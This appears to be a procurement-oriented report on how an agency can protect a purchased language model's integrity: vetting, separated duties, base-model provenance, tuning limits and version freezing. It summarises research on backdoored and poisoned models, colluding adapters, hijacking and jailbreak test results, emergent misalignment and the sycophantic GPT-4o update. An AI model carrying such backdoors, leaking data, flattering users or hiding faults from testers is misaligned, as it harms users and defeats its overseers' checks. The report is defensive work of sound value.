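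Vetting employees does not protect against stolen credentials, because an attacker can use a loyal employee's login. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers tricking engineers at an AI company into giving up their logins, then studying the company's data filters from the inside.

The threat of prosecution strengthens vetting somewhat, and Banerjee and Aarne cite it as one reason they consider insider attacks only moderately likely. But as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to corrupt a model.

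Nationality rules and security clearances mainly address recruitment or coercion by foreign governments. A nationality rule excludes many harmless people and admits any citizen with a grudge, a political cause or a foreign paymaster. A clearance is more useful because investigators look at the individual, but they still have to judge what that person will do. Neither does much to stop an executive who wants the model to favour the company's interests. Both measures also apply only to the people the contract covers, so a vendor whose staff are all cleared citizens could still start from a base model trained by people outside the contract.

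### Limiting what one person can do

Separation of duties means no single person controls every step of a sensitive process. For example, the engineer who trains the agency's model should not also run its release tests or manage the logs. This makes a lone insider or a single stolen account much less dangerous. It also helps catch honest mistakes, because the tester doesn't share all the engineer's assumptions. It fails when the engineer and tester collude, when one manager can give orders to both, or when an administrator's account has access to everything.

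Two-person approval applies the same idea to individual changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for datasets, filters and the release of new models. They also want someone independent to check that the model in use matches the approved one.

A simple calculation shows how much a second approval could help. Suppose 500 people can change the model, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being willing to corrupt it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is

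1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If every change needs two people, an attack needs at least two willing insiders, who would also have to find each other. The chance that the group contains at least two falls to about 9%. With only ten people, the chance of at least one willing insider is about 1%, and the chance of two is about 1 in 22,000.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for illustration. Real insiders are not independent, because a foreign service that has recruited one employee can try to recruit another. The calculation also assumes the second person would recognise a bad change. A tired reviewer may approve anything from a trusted colleague, and even a careful one can miss poisoned examples that look harmless. And as xAI found, a required approval protects a model only if nobody can skip it. An agency should ask whether the vendor's software blocks unapproved changes or the vendor only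 has a policy against them.

Logs help investigators work out who did what. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and an auditor who had kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere would still notice.

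This protects the record from an insider who wants to cover their tracks, but actions that were never logged will still be missing, and anything a thief does with a stolen login will appear under the victim's name. An honest mistake can also be logged accurately without anyone realising it was a mistake. xAI evidently had some record of the May change, because it could give the time almost to the minute, but it took nearly two days to publish an explanation.

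Training is particularly hard to log because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot of the model each time, possibly along with the data and settings used, but they expect this to create severe storage problems. At two bytes per weight, saving even a 13-billion-parameter model at each of 100,000 steps would take 2.6 petabytes. A vendor can more realistically log who changed the code, data and settings, and save the weights at intervals. It can later use those logs to produce signed build records for the buyer.

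### AI agents on the development team

Vetting covers less of the work when AI agents write much of a vendor's code. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Nobody independent has verified the figure, and the prospectus does not define a "contribution". Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, so it benefits from a high number. Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

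Besides writing code, Claude helps to run experiments, produce training data, carry out evaluations and safety audits, and review code, according to Anthropic. An agent could therefore affect most of what the people in the table control, even though background checks don't cover it.

Vetted employees still direct these agents and approve their work, but they have far more of it to read. Anthropic says that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024. If a reviewer once needed 20 minutes to read a colleague's daily output, reading 45 times as much with the same care would take 15 hours. Much of the new code may be routine, so the real burden could be smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found signs of this strain in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI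 agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This suggests that reviewers were still catching problems, but the longer reviews give companies a reason to review less.

More people are changing code as well. Managers at Anthropic now submit twice as many code changes as before, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A vendor that vets only its engineers will miss some of the people whose instructions end up in the product.

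Agents also make a second approval less effective. Corrupting one employee does not corrupt another, but two copies of an agent have the same weights, so a backdoor in one is in both. If one copy writes a change and another approves it, the vendor gets little of the protection calculated for two people.

Vetting an agent would start with its provenance: which model it is, who trained it and whether anyone has changed it since. The agent would then be tested, though testing has a major limitation, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed to find a planted loyalty by questioning a model. For as long as it is used, the agent should have its own login with narrow permissions, work in an isolated environment and be unable to edit its own logs or tests. A person, or a model from an unrelated developer, should approve its changes to data and training code.

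In some ways an agent is easier to vet than a person. The vendor can record everything it does, give it the same task a thousand times, and confirm with a hash that its weights haven't changed since the last test. But the threat of prison does not deter it, and one hidden fault could affect every task the vendor gives it.

### The case for a small trusted team

When the team is small, fewer people can betray the vendor or lose a password, and each is easier to supervise. The vendor also owns the computers, so it decides who can write to which files, what gets logged and which checks to run without warning. An attacker has to work around those choices, often without knowing all of them. Insiders know more than outsiders about where monitoring is weak, but even they can't be sure they know about every check.

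But a very small team may be unable to separate duties. If three people build the agency's model, the one who trains it may also have to test it, and the other two may not understand the work well enough to question it. Trust within the team can also make reviews less careful.

The more basic objection is that vetting concerns people's intentions and background, while many faults come from honest mistakes or from people outside the team. For instance, the team may tune the model on examples from a supplier. The public can sometimes affect training too, even if nobody on the vendor's staff does anything wrong. Some developers use customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to improve their models, and Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could coax a model into giving biased answers and then rate those answers highly.

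If the agency can win only one concession from the vendor, an enforced second approval for every change to the data, training code, weights and system prompt would probably protect it more than a nationality rule. The second approval would guard against a disgruntled intern, a stolen password and some honest mistakes, regardless of staff nationality. The agency should also ask who can bypass the approval in an emergency, and who finds out when they do.

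## Controlling which base model and components are used

A second approval covers changes that the vendor's own staff make, but most of what the model learns comes earlier, when the base model is trained on data that other people chose. A buyer can therefore limit which base model and other components the vendor may use. These limits usually name a country, a company or a type of model, but one product can contain parts from several countries and companies.

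### What a product inherits

Suppose the agency's vendor downloads a base model and adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights like those LoRA trains, to improve its handling of legal documents. The vendor then compresses the model and runs it on a server. In this diagram, an arrow means "goes into":

- Web text, licensed text and other models' answers → base model
- Base model + legal adapter → combined model
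- Combined model → compressed model
- Compressed model + tokenizer + settings files + serving software → the summaries that analysts read

The base model supplies the product's command of language and most of its general knowledge. It also brings any bias or backdoor its developer left in it, and the vendor's tuning may not remove these.

The tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens that the model processes. A model is trained with a particular tokenizer, so the vendor can rarely replace the tokenizer later. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split other languages into more pieces, which makes them slower and more expensive to process. A tampered tokenizer could give the model different words from those in the original text, even if every weight was correct.

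A model's file format affects how easily someone can hide malicious code in the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends formats that cannot execute code and notes that they rarely have significant downsides, so buyers can reasonably require them. These formats do not affect what the model's weights do.

Models are usually compressed by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. This changes many weights slightly, so the compressed model differs slightly from the one tested earlier. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it ran a compressed version because the developer appeared to serve that version itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the testers reproduced two of the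 developer's benchmark results to check that performance had not dropped much. This is a sensible check of general ability, but it would not reveal a change in a rare behaviour.

The serving software loads the model, assembles its prompts and often filters the model's inputs and outputs. It may also fetch documents from a database for the model to read. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that an attacker who controlled the filters could bypass them for chosen users or queries while security monitoring showed nothing unusual.

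A buyer may not know which base model a product uses. In March 2026, Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users had already spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor had a commercial reason to look beyond American suppliers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that the company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on their models.

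A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the base model. That figure is a poor guide to how much behaviour the product inherited, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 0.00016% of a model's training tokens. For Composer 2.5, Cursor again started with Kimi's weights, trained them further on code and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Cursor has not disclosed the added training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

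### What official tests of Chinese models found

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models, and CAISI has evaluated several of them.

For its first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

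- **Hijacking:** Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- **Jailbreaking:** With a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
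- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- **Capability and cost:** The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less money, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported.

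The hijacking result matters most to the agency, because its system would read documents written by strangers. But it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with DeepSeek's models, since a model can be easy to hijack because its developer put little effort into preventing it. None of CAISI's main findings concerned a planted backdoor.

The report's political context is also a reason for some caution. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation was part of a White House plan to maintain American leadership in AI. CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk, it warned that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and said it was not asserting any model's superiority.

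CAISI's later evaluations make it harder to generalise about Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English. An agency that tested the model only in English would therefore miss most of the bias. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI used a larger set of questions.

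In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, because a buyer running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would not get any by default. The comparison is useful for choosing a product, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights themselves.

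The same month, CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This result is worrying for potential victims of such attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would summarise a case file faithfully.

### Political words and insecure code

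CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated whether political bias could affect nonpolitical work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes its tests of the original DeepSeek-R1 weights, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, such as one saying the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model, and had another language model grade the security of the code.

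When nothing was added to the prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 16% for a Western open model, as Lawfare reported. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied.

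The size of the security effect is somewhat uncertain. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Because the Tibet example was picked from 121 versions, part of that difference is probably due to chance. The grading model was 91% accurate when CrowdStrike compared it with a human on 85 answers, but political words in the code could have influenced its grades. The refusals are stronger evidence of political bias because they do not depend on fine judgements about code.

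CrowdStrike said it lacked enough information to determine the cause. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It found it more plausible that training R1 to follow China's rules on AI content had taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. That would resemble, in reverse, the experiment in which tuning on insecure code made models endorse violence.

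More thorough testing of R1 cannot show outsiders whether the behaviour was deliberate, because an attack and an accident could produce the same result. DeepSeek could examine its training data and instructions to staff, or train a version without the political material and see whether the effect disappeared. Other researchers could look for the effect in R1's base model, which DeepSeek also released. This might show when the behaviour appeared, but not whether anyone intended it.

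The same bias appeared in a model with an American base. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that this version often had even stronger biases. A buyer who asks only where the base weights came from would overlook the model whose answers were used in training.

### Comparing the possible rules

| Rule | Risk that falls | Risk that remains | What the buyer gives up |
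|---|---|---|---|
| Approved countries or vendors only | A hostile government puts pressure on the developer | Poisoned web text, insiders, undeclared foreign parts | Some cheap models and many strong open-weight ones |
| Open-weight models only | Someone replaces the model without the buyer knowing | Anything already in the published weights | The most capable models and their developers' extra safeguards |
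| Models trained in-house only | An earlier developer tampers with the base model | Poisoned data and the vendor's own insiders | A lot of money and usually a lot of capability |
| Small or interpretable models only | Faults go unnoticed because the system is hard to understand | Hidden behaviour in small neural networks | Fluent writing and the ability to handle unfamiliar documents |

A rule restricting models by country of origin makes sense when a government can force developers to change their models. It may also give the buyer a company it can sue. But American origin did not prevent Grok 4 from looking up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. To have much effect, the rule must also cover every model whose weights or answers were used to build the product.

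A buyer that can use closed American models gives up little capability by following the rule. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The main drawback is price, since V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that V4 Pro did better on the tests its developer had chosen to report than on CAISI's own, so the acquiring agency shouldn't rely on a developer's scores.

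Requiring open weights gives the agency more control after delivery. It can keep its own copy of the model, run it without an internet connection and test it as often as it likes, and nobody can swap the model on a remote server. The agency also becomes responsible for the safeguards, which anyone who controls the weights can remove.

The agency would also give up some performance. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, but CAISI rated it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. An agency that demanded both American origin and open weights could use neither GLM-5.2 nor the best closed models.

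If the vendor trains its own base model, the agency no longer has to trust an earlier developer, but training is expensive. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is 4.4 million chip-hours, or about $9 million at $2 an hour, before staff, data and failed runs. Meta trained a model of roughly this scale in 2024, and the best models have improved greatly since then. The vendor would probably still use web text, and might use other companies' models to generate training data.

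A small model takes fewer resources to test, but being small does not make it understandable. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked in a model with 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards but far too large for anyone to read. An auditor can, however, follow every step of a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Such a program could extract dates from standard forms, though it couldn't write a good summary. The agency could use simple programs where they work well and keep the language model for the rest. A simple program could also check that every party named on a form appears in the summary.

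The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests choosing models that report their reasoning. CrowdStrike's tests show why this offers limited protection. In some cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for completing the task, sometimes including code, and then refused to help. A reader who saw only the plan would have expected a normal answer.

### What weights and hashes can show

Someone with the weights can run the model without its usual filters, as CrowdStrike did, or examine its internal activity for signs of hidden behaviour. But the weights contain no record of how the model was trained, such as which documents it learned from or who chose them, and very different training processes can lead to the same answers on every test an inspector tries.

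A matching hash shows that the agency's copy of a model is the file the developer published, but it doesn't show that the file was sound. The same limit applies to hashes of training data.

The agency can learn more if the developer also publishes its training data and code. The Australian guidance describes reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its published components and check that they get the same result. For a large language model, this would mean paying to repeat the whole training run. Small rounding differences between chips can also change the final weights, and then the hashes would not match even if everyone had been honest.

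### Why approving each part is not enough

A vendor might select every component from an approved list and still deliver a system that nobody has tested. Let W be the base model's weights, and let A and B be the changes that two adapters make to them. An inspector tests W + A and W + B and finds nothing wrong. The customer then loads both adapters and runs W + A + B, a third model. A neural network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so the inspector cannot infer from the two earlier tests how this model behaves.

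Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, created adapters that seemed harmless when tested individually but made several open-weight models comply with harmful requests when loaded together. The attack needed no trigger phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different attack, in which merging one tampered adapter with an ordinary one cut a small model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98–99% to 9–10%, with little effect on its normal work.

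Ding considers it computationally impractical to test every combination of adapters. A library of 20 adapters allows 190 pairs and more than a million selections. This is a serious problem for platforms where users can load any adapters they like. A vendor with one finished product has a much easier task because it only needs to test the combination it delivers.

Other components can interact in a similar way. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested fifteen deployments and found that supporting files which looked harmless when inspected separately could together change a system's output without changing the model's weights.

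The agency should therefore ask for an AI bill of materials, as the Australian guidance also recommends. This is a list of everything in the product, and it should cover the base model, any models that supplied training answers, the tokenizer, adapters, compression method, settings files and serving software, with exact versions. The vendor should then test the complete system in the form the agency will use, and repeat the tests whenever it changes a part, even for what it considers a routine update.

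## Controlling how the model is tuned

Vendors tune models to change their behaviour, so an agency buying a model has good reason to want a say in how they do it. The agency can restrict the methods a vendor uses, the goals it trains towards, the people who rate the model's answers and the updates it makes later. How far these limits protect integrity depends partly on whether clean tuning removes faults that came with the base model and whether tuning creates new ones.

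### Methods of tuning and possible limits

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes the models in ChatGPT. The base model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

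An agency can read the examples that a model imitates, although subliminal learning can hide a trait in innocent-looking text. Reinforcement learning leaves less to read, because the model writes its own answers and the developer supplies only scores. The agency can ask for a list of the reward signals and how much each one counts. Suppose a vendor combines a quality score Q with a user-approval score U:

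R = (1 − s)·Q + s·U,

where s is the share of the reward that depends on approval. A candid answer might score 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. With s at 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. With s at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The scores are invented, but they show how a modest change in one setting can reverse what the model learns.

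If the vendor uses an adapter, the agency can still check the base model's weights with a hash and can remove the adapter if it causes trouble. But requiring the adapter to be small does little to limit its effects. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes a grid of weights by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, that takes 8,192 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the grid. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even a single rank-1 adapter can make a model misbehave on subjects far outside its tuning data.

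System instructions do not change the model's weights. The agency can read them and the vendor can reverse them in minutes, but the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions show that changing them needs the same approval as any other change.

| Restriction | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of approved examples only | Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour | Faults in the examples or the base model |
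| Agreed reward signals, with the share each one has | An unannounced shift towards pleasing users | Signals that measure the wrong thing |
| Approved raters and no public ratings | Outsiders who steer the model with false ratings | Biases that the raters share |
| No updates without notice and a new test | Surprise changes after delivery | Known faults that stay in use during testing |

### Whether clean tuning removes an inherited backdoor

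A backdoor in a base model may survive when a vendor tunes the model on clean data. Training corrects a model only on the examples it sees, so if the trigger never appears in them, nothing directly penalises the hidden behaviour. The backdoor may still fade, because neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, but only as a side effect of other changes.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors and then gave them safety training. One backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that this backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Hubinger and colleagues also tested training on good examples and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour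 and then train the model to stop it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoors could survive all three methods, and that adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model trained that way could behave well whenever testers guessed its trigger slightly wrong.

Hubinger's team started with models they had compromised themselves. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Malice in Agentland*, using agents that work with software tools or browse the web. Their backdoor made an agent leak a user's confidential information. They then simulated a developer who downloads a compromised model and tunes it on clean data. They tuned the tool-using agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the web agents on the original data source with every poisoned example removed, which should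 have given tuning an unusually good chance of removing the backdoor.

The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of the tool-use tests and all the web tests. Success on ordinary tasks improved at first, so a vendor watching only that measure would have thought the tuning was going well. A detector that looked for unusual activity linked to the changes from tuning caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and every harmless web task.

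Reinforcement learning did no better. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored tool-using model on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, the model's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while also leaking someone's data.

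These models were fairly small, and the ones tuned on clean data already had strong backdoors. Poisoned examples had made up half of the earlier tool-use data and a quarter of the web data. A dishonest developer of base models could poison that much data. Weaker backdoors may fade more easily, as Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor did with further training on clean text.

Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without using any knowledge of the trigger. They added a new backdoor with a known trigger to a compromised agent with 8 billion parameters, then trained the agent to ignore that trigger. Adding the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones across 115 experiments, and the further training removed nearly all the rest. When a model started with two to four backdoors, adding the new one erased only about 36% of them. In one model they examined internally,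 traces of the original trigger remained after the bad behaviour had gone.

This is a promising result, but the researchers could measure their success only because they had planted the original backdoors. A vendor that suspects an unknown backdoor could follow the same steps but could not tell whether they had worked. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, calls complete removal an unsolved problem and warns that weaknesses may remain after treatment. If a vendor proposes to make a doubtful base model safe by tuning it on clean data, the agency should ask for a different base model.

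### How narrow tuning causes broad faults

Tuning can also damage a sound base model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then endorsed violence, praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

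How often the tuned model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model would behave in general.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets on which Betley's team also tuned models. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone did not seem to be enough to cause it. It mattered that the assistant was giving insecure code to people who had not asked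 for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and reviewers are less likely to notice it. Rewarding a model for wrong answers through reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment, so an agency cannot avoid the problem by using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples.

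Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tuned on insecure code showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if tuning on insecure code made it worse than tuning on secure code did, since any tuning can weaken a model's safeguards a little. Tuning on other data can produce the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

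Researchers disagree about why the damage spreads so far. One theory is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that bad examples strengthen the nasty ones. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, called the "toxic persona", that grew stronger in misaligned models. Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced the misbehavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar patterns in open models to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a related set of patterns throughout tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

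These interventions are good evidence that the patterns help to cause the misbehaviour, but they don't explain why tuning on bad code strengthens those patterns. Another theory attributes the effect to the intentions that the examples imply, and the comparison with code for teaching supports it. A third attributes it to the training process. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during tuning and found that the models had learned most of the coding task before broad misalignment appeared. The theories are compatible, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the question as unresolved.

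The timing suggests that stopping the tuning earlier is a simple remedy. In five of the seven tuning runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, they could have avoided it by using an earlier copy of the model that had learned at least 90% of the task. Wang and colleagues largely reversed the misalignment afterwards with a few hundred harmless examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that there are now several quick ways to realign an affected model.

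However, some remedies may only hide the fault from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good conversational answers. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another test, they tuned a misaligned model on 10,000 good conversations. With the same formatting instruction, it still gave misaligned answers, but only 0.41% of the time.

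The insecure code with a legitimate purpose had seemed harmless in the original comparison, but in a later test, GPT-4.1 models tuned on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the tuning data. GPT-4o showed no such clear effect.

The result is much like a backdoor triggered by the style of the bad examples, except that nobody created it on purpose. An agency should therefore test a tuned model with prompts that look like its tuning data, including the same templates, headings and file formats. Standard safety questions are likely to miss this kind of fault.

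### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The experiments used deliberately bad data, but routine tuning by an experienced developer can also go wrong. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

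OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody had to submit false ratings, because sincere users liked being agreed with.

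Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for how models should behave already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. A buyer that writes a similar objective into a contract can hold the vendor to that standard, but it also needs a test of whether the model meets it.

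OpenAI noticed the problem within days because so many people were using the model. A vendor would receive far fewer complaints about a model that a few dozen analysts use on confidential files. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and had described the changes in too little detail in its release notes. It promised to explain future updates, including subtle ones, and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

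### Freezing versions and testing again

The evidence the agency has when it accepts a model covers one set of weights running with particular instructions and software. Any vendor update or tuning by the agency produces a different model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists an attack in which a backdoor emerges only after the user tunes the model. The agency could test the delivered model thoroughly, find nothing because the backdoor was not yet active, and then activate it by tuning the model on its own harmless case files.

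Compression usually makes smaller changes, but they can still matter. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and in the simplest setting it picks the word with the highest score. Suppose "granted" scores 5.02 and "denied" scores 5.01 in a summary of a permit decision. If compression lowers the first score by 0.02, the model writes "denied", and the rest of the summary continues from that error. Average performance could look unchanged.

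The agency can protect itself by freezing the version it has accepted. If it runs the model itself, it keeps the weights, tokenizer, instructions, settings and software together, and uses hashes to confirm that none of them has changed. If it uses the vendor's servers, it needs a contract that names a fixed version and requires notice of any change. It also needs to know how long the vendor will keep that version running, since if the vendor retires it after three months, the agency will have to switch to a different version then.

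Each new version then needs testing, which can take a lot of staff time. If the vendor updates the model every month and a person needs five minutes to check each summary in the 3,000-document test for everyday failures, the agency will spend 3,000 hours a year on checking, more than one full-time job. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so testing only those would have taken less than half as long. But an agency that tests only major updates could miss a harmful one, since OpenAI had expected the sycophantic update to be fairly subtle.

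Running the old and new versions on the same documents is an efficient way to find new errors in everyday work. If their summaries differ in substance for 10% of the 3,000 documents, people can read those 300 pairs first. This comparison will not find errors that both versions make, or a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the documents, so the agency still needs separate tests for those.

Freezing a version also delays repairs. An agency that took two weeks to test each update would never have used the sycophantic GPT-4o, because OpenAI began withdrawing it after four days. But if the frozen version already had a fault, the same two weeks of testing would leave users without the fix. Attackers might learn of the fault from the vendor's announcement and exploit it while the agency was still testing.

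If an update introduces a fault, the agency can go back to the last accepted version, provided it has kept that version ready to run. If every accepted version has the fault, the agency needs an emergency procedure. This might involve switching off the affected function, running a short test of the repair and the most important tasks, and completing the full tests afterwards. The agency should decide in advance who can authorise this procedure and how long a partly tested version may stay in use.

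## Bias and faults that nobody intended

A frozen version keeps the model's existing faults, some of which may come from people who followed every rule. Emergent misalignment starts with bad examples, but loyal staff can also train a model on approved data, test it honestly and still deliver one that serves some people worse than others or fails on unfamiliar cases. The clearest evidence comes from tools that score people or classify images. These are simpler than language models, so researchers can more easily see what went wrong.

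### Predicting the wrong thing

A prediction tool learns from past cases, and its developers must choose which recorded outcome, called the label, it should predict. Records often lack the outcome the developers care about, so they choose something close to it.

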